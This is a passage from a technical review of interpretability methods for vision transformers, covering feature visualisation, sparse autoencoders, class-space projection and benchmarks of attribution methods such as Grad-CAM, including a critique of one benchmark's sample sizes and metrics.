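| ViT group | Grün and colleagues | Zhang and Zhu | Qin and colleagues | Ibrahim and Shafiq |
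|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common attribution: gradients, relevance | deconvolutional | diagnosis | DeconvNet | feature relevance, visualisation |
| Common attribution: masking | input modification | diagnosis | – | feature relevance, visualisation |
| Attention-based | – | – | – | – |
| Pruning-based | – | – | only as an application | perhaps simplification |
| Inherently explainable | – | explainable models | – | modification |
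| Other tasks | – | spread over several classes | – | – |
| No group: what internal units represent | input reconstruction | visualisation, disentanglement | activation maximisation, inversion, dissection | perhaps simplification |

Methods based on gradients, masking and interpretable design carry over from convolutional networks (CNNs) to vision transformers (ViTs). Gradient methods require only a differentiable network, masking requires only the network's output, and prototypes moved from ProtoPNet to ViTs with changes to how they are matched. Class activation maps carry over less well. Panda and colleagues write that skip connections, non-local attention and unstable gradients harm Grad-CAM on ViTs. Jo and colleagues point out that a CNN's local receptive fields, the limited areas of the image that its units respond to, give explanations a natural basis that ViTs lack.

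Attention reading has no counterpart in the older schemes and can't be applied to an ordinary CNN, which has no attention weights or class token. Token pruning is also new, because a convolution can't simply skip a position. Pruning itself is older, but Qin and colleagues want to use interpretation to decide what to prune, whereas Kashefi and colleagues reverse this and treat the result of pruning as an explanation.

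The ViT survey has almost nothing in the last row. Kashefi and colleagues mention feature visualisation in their introduction but give it no group. The closest entries are DINO, whose attention maps show something about how the model represents an image, and Ma and colleagues' study of how patches interact. The gap is partly because the survey concentrates on classification, as surveys of CNNs had also begun to do. But research on what the units of a ViT represent existed by then, and it has grown a lot since.

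### Feature visualisation in a ViT

Ghiasi and colleagues published *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* in December 2022, eleven months before the survey by Kashefi and colleagues. They used activation maximisation and first had to decide what to maximise. Queries, keys and values were the obvious candidates because they are distinctive to transformers, but maximising them produced uninterpretable images.

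The method worked on the wide middle of the feed-forward layer, where ViT-B/16 expands each token to 3,072 numbers. Each of these numbers is a unit, and it has one value per patch. Ghiasi and colleagues looked for the image that maximises a unit's total over all patches *p*:

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left(\sum_p a_{i,l,p}(x) - \lambda\,\mathrm{TV}(x)\right)$$

TV (total variation) measures how much neighbouring pixels differ, so penalising it favours smooth images. Random shifts, noise and colour changes also keep the search from settling on patterns that activate the unit but mean nothing to a person. Ghiasi and colleagues showed every synthetic image beside the real photographs that activated the same unit most.

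The photographs are a necessary check on the synthetic images. For one unit of a CLIP model, the synthetic image looked like a crowd of people, but the photographs had only repetition in common, as each showed many copies of some object. Someone who saw only the synthetic image would have mislabeled the unit. Other CLIP units responded to equally abstract properties, such as a view from above, probably because the model learned from captions.

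Ghiasi and colleagues found that ViT features, like those of CNNs, progress from simple patterns in the early layers to whole objects in the late ones. When they laid out a unit's values on the patch grid, the values usually marked the part of the photograph that matched the unit's feature, even in deep layers. Only the last layer spread the information over all patches. This supports using heat maps that put token scores back on the grid, except at the few outlier tokens that Darcet and colleagues found to hold information about the whole image.

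It is less clear why the search failed on the queries, keys and values. Their low dimension may force each number to represent many features at once. The search may also need different penalties for them, so they may still represent something a person could recognise.

### Tokens in class space

Because of the residual connections, a token keeps the same 768 dimensions throughout ViT-B/16, so the classifier at the end of the network can also take a token from the middle. *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) uses this idea, adapted from research on language models. This is harder in a typical CNN, because the number of channels changes from stage to stage.

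The classifier is a matrix *E* with one row per class. For token *i* after layer ℓ, the projection is

$$s_i^{(\ell)} = E\,x_i^{(\ell)}$$

This gives one score per class for every token and layer, without any training. Vilas and colleagues then checked how high the correct class ranks. If "gull" ranks 400th of 1,000 classes for a token on a gull's wing after layer 3, and second after layer 10, the token's vector has moved towards that class between those layers.

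Vilas and colleagues found that patch tokens also come to represent the class. Blocking attention between tokens weakened this effect, so a patch token's class representation depends partly on other tokens. The attention and feed-forward layers contributed to the effect in different ways. Vilas and colleagues also used the projection to find image regions that matter for a class. Panda and colleagues, whose team includes Vilas and Roig, describe this method as combining attention with gradient information to measure how regions contribute to a class representation inside the network.

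The projection alone is interpretation, not explanation, because a patch token that points towards "gull" affects the label only if the class token later takes in information from it.

The class space also has directions only for the ImageNet classes. Properties such as "wing" or "wet" appear in the projection only if they raise the score of some class, so a token could hold a great deal of information that the projection doesn't show. Linear probes, which are small classifiers trained on the tokens, can search for any property with labelled examples, but they may find information that the model never uses. Vilas and colleagues count their method's reliance on the model's own classifier as an advantage.

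### Sparse autoencoders

Network dissection and activation maximisation both examine a network's existing units, but a network may represent more features than it has units. Suppose a layer has two units and represents feathers, water and wheels by three directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit has the value −0.5 for both water and wheels, so nobody could work out its meaning from that unit alone.

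A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the directions. It is a small separate network that turns an activation vector *x* into a much longer vector *z*, and then *z* back into an approximation of *x*:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries of *z* to zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. Each column of $W_d$ is a learned direction, and the matching entry of *z* measures how strongly that direction is present. In the example, an SAE with three entries could have one each for feathers, water and wheels. For a ViT, *x* is usually a token, so each learned direction gives a map over the patches, as a filter does.

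To find out whether such directions are easier to interpret than the original units, Pach and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, from 2025, scored each unit by how alike its favourite images are. With $a_n$ for the unit's activation on image *n* and $s_{nm}$ for the similarity of two images according to another network, the score is

$$\mathrm{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} a_n a_m}$$

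Suppose two photographs of gulls have a similarity of 0.9, and a photograph of a car has a similarity of 0.2 to each of them. A unit that responds with 1 to the gulls and 0.1 to the car scores 0.78, while a unit that responds with 1 to all three scores 0.43. CLIP's SAE units scored much higher than its original neurons. The score depends on the network that measures similarity, so a unit for "repetition" would score low if that network gave a crowd and a shelf of bottles a low similarity.

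Pach and colleagues also changed the values of single SAE units in CLIP, which supplied image features to a language model, and this changed what the language model wrote about the image. Stevens and colleagues make such interventions central to *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, also from 2025. They guess what a direction means from the patches that activate it, then raise or lower it in the tokens and check whether the output changes as expected. This test gives stronger evidence than a collection of matching pictures. They also find directions in CLIP that respond to the same concept across visual styles, but no equivalent in DINOv2.

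*Into the Rabbit Hull*, a 2025 paper by Fel and colleagues, describes a dictionary of 32,000 directions for DINOv2 and which of them different tasks use. Outlining objects relied on directions for boundaries, and estimating depth relied on several groups that matched known visual cues for distance. Classification used some directions that Fel and colleagues call "Elsewhere", which are active everywhere in the image except on the object.

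An Elsewhere direction for rabbits is active on the grass, but only when there is a rabbit in the picture. Network dissection would find little overlap with rabbits and might label the direction a grass detector. The grass tokens carry information about the rabbit, so a heat map that highlights them might be mistaken for evidence that the model relies on the background. Removing the rabbit and leaving the grass could show which of the two the activity depends on.

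In *Archetypal SAE*, an earlier paper from 2025, Fel and colleagues showed that training an SAE again on similar data can produce a noticeably different dictionary, a weakness that filters don't have. They made the directions more stable by building them only from mixtures of real data points. In the DINOv2 study, they also found that the representations are partly dense, so sparse directions may not be the right way to describe them. They suggest that a token is a blend of typical examples, such as one from a set of animals and another from a set of colours.

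### What takes the place of the filter

A convolutional filter gathers values from a fixed neighbourhood and tests them for a pattern. A ViT largely divides these two jobs between different parts.

An attention head gathers content from other positions, which vary with the image, whereas a convolutional filter always takes input from neighbouring positions. A head can specialise. In INTR, for example, each of eight heads attended to a different cue of the painted bunting. But ViT-B/16 has only 144 heads, and each passes on 64 numbers per token, so one head can carry many different features. Naming a head after a single concept therefore repeats, on a larger scale, the mistake that Net2Vec exposed in naming filters this way.

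The units of the feed-forward layer do most of the testing for visual patterns, and they are built as filters. Each unit applies the same weights at every patch and produces a map, as a convolution with a window of one position does. ViT-B/16 has 36,864 of these units over its 12 layers. Network dissection could run on their maps almost unchanged, but the results would be coarse, because the top 0.5% of activations on a grid of 196 patches is about one patch per image on average. Feature visualisation worked on exactly these units, which also suggests that they are the nearest equivalent to convolutional filters.

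Tokens are poor candidates for features, although they are prominent in explanations. A patch token corresponds to one position in a CNN's feature map, with the values of all channels at that position, so asking what it detects is like asking what the top left corner of the map detects. The class token has no fixed position, but it also holds features rather than being one.

Learned directions come closest to what researchers hoped a filter would be, a part of the model with one nameable meaning. They aren't specific to transformers, since Net2Vec learned combinations of filters for the same reason and SAEs can also be trained on CNNs. A trained network's filters and feed-forward units are fixed, but the directions an SAE finds in it also depend on the SAE's size, training data and sparsity penalty. A claim that a ViT "has a beak detector" can therefore refer to a unit of the model or to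 a direction from one particular autoencoder. In the second case, it is worth training another autoencoder to check whether a beak direction appears again.

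## Whether findings on convolutional networks hold for transformers

Much of what researchers know about the quality of attribution methods comes from experiments on CNNs. If those results held for transformers, someone with a new model could use the method that did best on ResNet-50, a standard CNN. And if methods in the same family performed alike, choosing the right family would be enough. In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 methods from four families on eight trained models: ResNet-50, ViT-B/16, Swin, PVT, MaxViT, MobileViT and two sizes of EfficientViT. The photographs came from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with exact object outlines, and every map explained the class the model predicted.

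### Three more measures

The energy-based Pointing Game uses the whole map instead of only its peak. It divides the sum of the scores inside the object's exact outline by the sum of all scores. A uniform map would score the fraction of the image that the object covers, which averages 0.18 in this benchmark.

Max-Sensitivity measures how stable an explanation map is. It adds slight noise to the photograph several times (three here), recomputes the map each time and records the largest change, so a lower score is better. A stable map isn't necessarily a good one, since a method that returned the same map for every photograph would get a perfect score of zero.

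Faithfulness Correlation works like the faithfulness score of Covert and colleagues, but hides random sets of a fixed number of pixels instead of patches. It correlates the drop in the class score with the sum of the scores the map gives the hidden pixels, so a map whose scores don't predict the drop gets about 0.

### What a method's family predicts

The table gives the ordinary Pointing Game score first and the energy-based one second. Saliency is the size of the gradient at each pixel, and VarGrad is the variance of the gradient over noisy copies of the image. The benchmark has no energy-based scores for LIME.

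| Method | Family | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | Swin-B | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | gradient | 0.82 / 0.44 | 0.65 / 0.30 | 0.62 / 0.29 | 0.66 / 0.38 |
| SmoothGrad | gradient | 0.97 / 0.46 | 0.85 / 0.40 | 0.79 / 0.37 | 0.92 / 0.45 |
| VarGrad | gradient | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.76 / 0.40 | 0.71 / 0.39 | 0.92 / 0.57 |
| Grad-CAM | class activation | 0.98 / 0.58 | 0.93 / 0.56 | 1.00 / 0.51 | 0.55 / 0.27 |
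| Grad-CAM++ | class activation | 0.97 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.44 | 1.00 / 0.50 | 0.56 / 0.30 |
| LIME | perturbation | 0.94 / – | 0.87 / – | 0.86 / – | 0.90 / – |
| Chance | – | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 | 0.61 / 0.18 |

A method's family is a poor guide to its quality. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad beats Saliency by 0.20 in the ordinary Pointing Game, though both use gradients. The two class-activation methods, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++, are 0.01 apart on ResNet-50 and 0.44 apart on ViT-B/16. But the family does help predict which models a method will fail on. Both class-activation methods do badly on both sizes of EfficientViT, and attention rollout can't run on the six transformers without a class token.

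To measure how well results transfer, Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by Pointing Game score on each model and correlated the rankings for every pair of models. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated rankings, the mean correlation was 0.35, with a 95% interval of 0.21 to 0.48. The correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 was only 0.17.

The two class-activation methods cause much of the disagreement, according to a recalculation from the published scores. Without them, the correlation between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 rises from 0.17 to 0.87, and the correlation between ResNet-50 and the smaller EfficientViT-B1 rises from −0.15 to 0.33. For ViT-B/16, leaving out Grad-CAM++ alone raises the correlation from 0.48 to 0.73. A ranking made on a CNN therefore predicts how most of these methods rank on the plain ViT fairly well, but it is unreliable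 for class-activation methods on EfficientViT.

Scoring against exact outlines also changes which methods score best. Grad-CAM's perfect scores on Swin, MaxViT and MobileViT fall to 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55, and no method exceeds 0.60 on any model. VarGrad equals or beats Grad-CAM on five of the eight models. Grad-CAM locates objects badly on EfficientViT-B2 by both measures, but with exact outlines it still scores above a uniform map.

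### Does EfficientViT have a final feature map?

Nishankar and colleagues' two papers give conflicting accounts of why Grad-CAM fails on EfficientViT. In *HiLRP*, they state that the model's linear attention leaves no final spatial feature map for Grad-CAM to read, and that the result is nearly uniform. In the benchmark, they measured the model's final output as a 7-by-7 map, the same size as in Swin and PVT.

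The August account is more credible, partly because Grad-CAM couldn't have produced any score without a spatial feature map. Nishankar and colleagues also measured how concentrated each heat map was, on a scale where 0 means perfectly even. Grad-CAM scored 0.75 on EfficientViT-B2 and 0.60 on ResNet-50, so its EfficientViT maps are concentrated, but often in the wrong place. Over 20 images, the strength of EfficientViT's final features varied across the grid about half as much as that of Swin's. They think linear attention spreads information over all positions, so that the features no longer mark where the object is. Classifying Grad-CAM as a method that requires a spatial feature map is therefore too weak, because each cell of the map must also still describe its own part of the image.

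### Why Grad-CAM++ becomes unstable

Grad-CAM gives each channel the average of its gradients. Grad-CAM++ first weights the gradient at each position of the map. For one position in one channel, the weight is

$$\alpha = \frac{D_2}{2D_2 + S\,D_3}$$

$D_2$ and $D_3$ are the second and third derivatives of the class score with respect to the value at that position, and *S* is the sum of the channel's values over the whole map. If $D_2$ is 1 and $S\,D_3$ is −1.9, the weight is 1/(2 − 1.9), or 10. If slight noise in the photograph moves $S\,D_3$ to −2.1, the weight becomes −10. Grad-CAM's weights can't explode in this way because they involve no such division.

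On ViT-B/16, Max-Sensitivity was 17.18 for Grad-CAM++ and 1.94 for Grad-CAM. On Swin, the two were almost equal (0.206 and 0.204). A second run on 100 images showed that a few images dominate the average. The median for Grad-CAM++ on ViT-B/16 was 2.03, but the highest value was 523, and 12 of the 100 maps were constant. On MaxViT, 78 of the 100 maps were constant.

Nishankar and colleagues attribute near-zero denominators to global attention. Every patch affects the class score through a shared softmax, so the third-derivative term sums positive and negative contributions and can cancel the rest of the denominator. They argue that when attention is limited to windows, the sum has few terms and the denominator stays away from zero.

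The pattern fits the argument, but the argument has gaps. *S* runs over all positions of the map in every model, however local the attention is. The layer used also differs between models. On Swin and MaxViT, the methods use the final feature map, which comes after all the attention layers. On ViT-B/16, they use the input of the last block because the final patch tokens receive no gradient, which leaves one attention step between the features and the class score. The contrast between ViT-B/16 and Swin may therefore come partly from the choice of layer. Neither explanation fits MaxViT well, since Grad-CAM++ failed there even though no attention layers follow the feature map. Measuring the denominator directly on each model would help determine the cause.

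The size of the instability also depends on the software. Plain Grad-CAM's Max-Sensitivity on ViT-B/16 fell from 1.94 to 0.27 in the second run, which used a different implementation. Wall and colleagues' audit of Grad-CAM papers gives reason to expect such differences.

### How many photographs?

Nishankar and colleagues state that every score in the benchmark is an average over 1,000 photographs, but the ordinary Pointing Game scores appear to be averages over far fewer. With 1,000 photographs, a score rounded to two decimals should end in an odd digit about half the time. In the columns for PVT, MaxViT, MobileViT and the two EfficientViTs, 53 of 55 scores end in an even digit. A sample of 50 would explain this, since each hit would add 0.02 to the score. The two exceptions, GradientSHAP on MaxViT and Grad-CAM on EfficientViT-B2, may come from separate runs.

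*HiLRP*, by Nishankar and colleagues, supports the suspicion. It reports the same 81 scores for 11 of the methods and says the full comparison used a sample of 100 images. The GradientSHAP scores differ between the papers. On EfficientViT-B1, for example, the score is 0.86 in the August paper and 0.64 in the September one.

With 50 photographs, a score of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.065, so many of the gaps between methods could be due to chance. Even with 100 photographs, Grad-CAM's 0.55 on EfficientViT-B2 is not reliably below the chance level of 0.61, but its fall from 0.98 on ResNet-50 is far too large to be due to chance. Noise of this size also makes rankings look less similar than they are, so the true transfer between models is probably better than 0.35. The energy-based scores may be more precise, because their table separately gives a sample size of 1,000.

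Three other limits affect the comparison:

- Nishankar and colleagues used a single random seed, although several of the methods rely on random noise or masks. A few extreme images produced most of VarGrad's Max-Sensitivity of 73.5 on Swin.
- The models range from about 9 to 88 million parameters, so the benchmark can't separate the effect of design from that of size. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) makes it less likely that size alone explains the pattern, but doesn't replace a test with models of equal size.
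- The benchmark takes the absolute value of every map before scoring it, so strong evidence against a class can become the map's peak. This penalises methods that report negative evidence but not Grad-CAM, which discards it.

### Why Faithfulness Correlation failed

The average Faithfulness Correlation was between −0.072 and 0.085 for every method on every model. A Friedman test, which checks whether some methods consistently rank above others, showed no evidence that the methods differed on this metric (p = 0.57), but it did show that they differed in Pointing Game score and Max-Sensitivity.

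The failure may have occurred because each trial hid only 224 of the photograph's 50,176 pixels, less than half a percent. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues instead attribute it to modern transformers being so robust that hiding an important region barely changes the output, but the convolutional ResNet-50 scored just as close to zero.

Each photograph also had only 20 trials. Correlations between 20 pairs of unrelated numbers vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√19, or 0.23. The reported standard deviations for single images are 0.22 to 0.25, roughly what random numbers would produce. The averages are also consistent with noise if the sample was 50 photographs, since their standard error would be about 0.03. With 1,000 photographs, the standard error would be 0.007, and a score of 0.085 would be clear evidence of a relationship.

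Removing the signs probably made the results worse, because hiding pixels that count against the class should raise the class score, but a map of absolute values predicts a fall. Nishankar and colleagues limit the benchmark's conclusion to these settings, which are mostly the defaults of a widely used toolkit.

### Measures that disagree on both kinds of network

Stassin and colleagues found a similar weakness on ViT-B/16 with 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The average Faithfulness Correlations of all the methods they tested differed by at most 0.029. When they compared two variants of one method image by image, the same variant scored better on at most 54% of the images, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

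They mainly tested whether different measures of the same quality agree. They computed 14 measures, including six of faithfulness, and compared the rankings of explanation methods that each produced. Only two agreed, Max-Sensitivity and a version that takes the average change instead of the largest. The group had previously studied the CNNs ResNet-50 and VGG16 on the same photographs. There too, the two sensitivity measures agreed and the faithfulness measures mostly did not, so the finding that faithfulness rankings are unreliable carries over from CNNs to transformers. The measures of how concentrated a map is agreed with each other more on the CNNs than on the transformers.

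A scoring error may explain part of the disagreement. Two of the six faithfulness measures, pixel flipping and selectivity, are forms of the positive perturbation test and differ mainly in whether they remove pixels or patches. A faithful map should give a small area under the curve in both, but Stassin and colleagues count a large area as good for pixel flipping and a small one as good for selectivity. If they ranked the methods that way, two nearly identical tests would appear to contradict each other. Such an error can't explain why the other four measures disagree.

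Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, proposed a new measure because the usual perturbation tests had trouble distinguishing advanced methods from random maps. Those tests remove pixels cumulatively, so they never measure the effect of the lowest-ranked pixels on an otherwise complete image. They also ignore how far apart the scores are. The new measure, SaCo, divides the ranked pixels into equal groups and hides each group separately. For every pair of groups, it checks whether the one with the higher total score $s$ had the larger effect on the model's confidence:

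$$F = \frac{\sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,(s_i - s_j)}{\sum_{i<j} |s_i - s_j|}$$

Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the order was right and −1 if it was wrong. Suppose three groups have scores of 6, 3 and 1, and hiding each one lowers the confidence by 0.3, 0.05 and 0.1 respectively. The first group is correctly ranked above the other two, which adds the score differences of 3 and 5. The second is wrongly ranked above the third, which subtracts 2. The result is (3 + 5 − 2)/(3 + 5 + 2), or 0.6.

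Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B. Most scored poorly on SaCo, although the metric did distinguish meaningful maps from random ones. Attention-based methods were more faithful when they used gradients and combined several layers. This result supports classifying methods by their components more strongly than the benchmark supports its four families. However, all three models are isotropic, so the result may not extend to Swin or EfficientViT.

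SaCo's rankings had correlations of only 0.18 to 0.22 with those of four existing measures, whose correlations with one another averaged 0.48. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that SaCo captures something the others miss. Low correlations don't establish that it captures faithfulness better, though, and SaCo has weaknesses. Squaring the scores in the example to 36, 9 and 1 raises the result from 0.6 to 0.77, even though the ranking stays the same. Because SaCo hides each group alone, it also underrates duplicated evidence, as leave-one-out does with the two elephant patches.

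### Relevance rules from CNNs

The LRP variant made for CNNs did poorly on a ViT, but *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) shows that such rules can work if they treat attention differently. It adapts αβ-LRP, a family of rules that includes the z⁺ rule and handles positive and negative contributions separately. Like HiLRP, the adaptation holds the attention weights constant. On ViT-B/16, it located objects better than every other method compared, including those designed for transformers. When gradients flowed through the whole attention block instead, the localisation score fell from 0.711 to 0.624.

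The paper introduces the winning method and chose the configuration by its localisation score, so an independent test might show a smaller lead. Still, the result suggests that older LRP performed poorly on ViTs more because it lacked rules for attention than because of the idea of propagating relevance.

### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of a trained model should depend on what the model learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two tests of this that Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018. The first replaces the weights with random values, either one layer at a time or cumulatively, and the second trains a model on shuffled labels. Both check whether the explanation map changes. On CNNs, guided backpropagation failed the first test, although it had produced the sharpest maps. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. In experiments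 by Stassin and colleagues, random maps ranked first in the weight test because a random map is different every time.

For ViTs, the results of randomisation tests depend heavily on how researchers compare the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of a small ViT and measured the cosine similarity between the maps before and after. Integrated Gradients changed most, with a cosine of 0.628. In the model's built-in map, the ranking of patches became negatively correlated with the original, and the top tenth of patches overlapped by 10.9%, about what chance would give. Yet the map's cosine was 0.963, which on its own would suggest that it had failed to respond to the randomisation.

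Cosine similarity is misleading for smooth maps without negative values. Two unrelated maps whose scores vary by about 1 around an average of 5 have a cosine of about 25/26, or 0.96. RISE kept a cosine near 1, possibly for the same reason, since its random masks give every pixel a substantial score. *qZACH-ViT* still treats the good perturbation results of RISE and gradient attention rollout with caution.

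Stassin and colleagues found the opposite for Integrated Gradients, which ranked poorly in their weight test on ViT-B/16. They used a different model, and a correlation instead of the cosine. One possible reason for the poor result is that the method multiplies gradients by the difference between the image and a blank baseline, so the outlines of the photograph can remain visible even when the weights are random.

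The choice of similarity measure matters just as much for CNNs. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the maps that a variant of LRP produced before and after. Their rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests that the weights made no difference to the maps, but their structural similarity was 0.45 to 0.56, which suggests a considerable effect.

Two other ViT studies report more favourable results for their own methods. Jeanneret and colleagues randomised HiT from the classifier backwards, and the correlation between its built-in maps and the originals fell below 0.5 after the first step, then levelled off. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of a small DeiT from the top down and showed that its method's maps broke up. Neither result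 shows how the methods would rank against others under the same comparison.

*Playing the Network Backward* treats relevance as a set of paths from the class score back to the pixels. It measures how much the distribution of these paths changes, rather than comparing the final pixel maps. This distance separated trained from randomised networks even where the maps stayed similar. A method can therefore appear insensitive to the weights because different paths happen to end at the same pixels.
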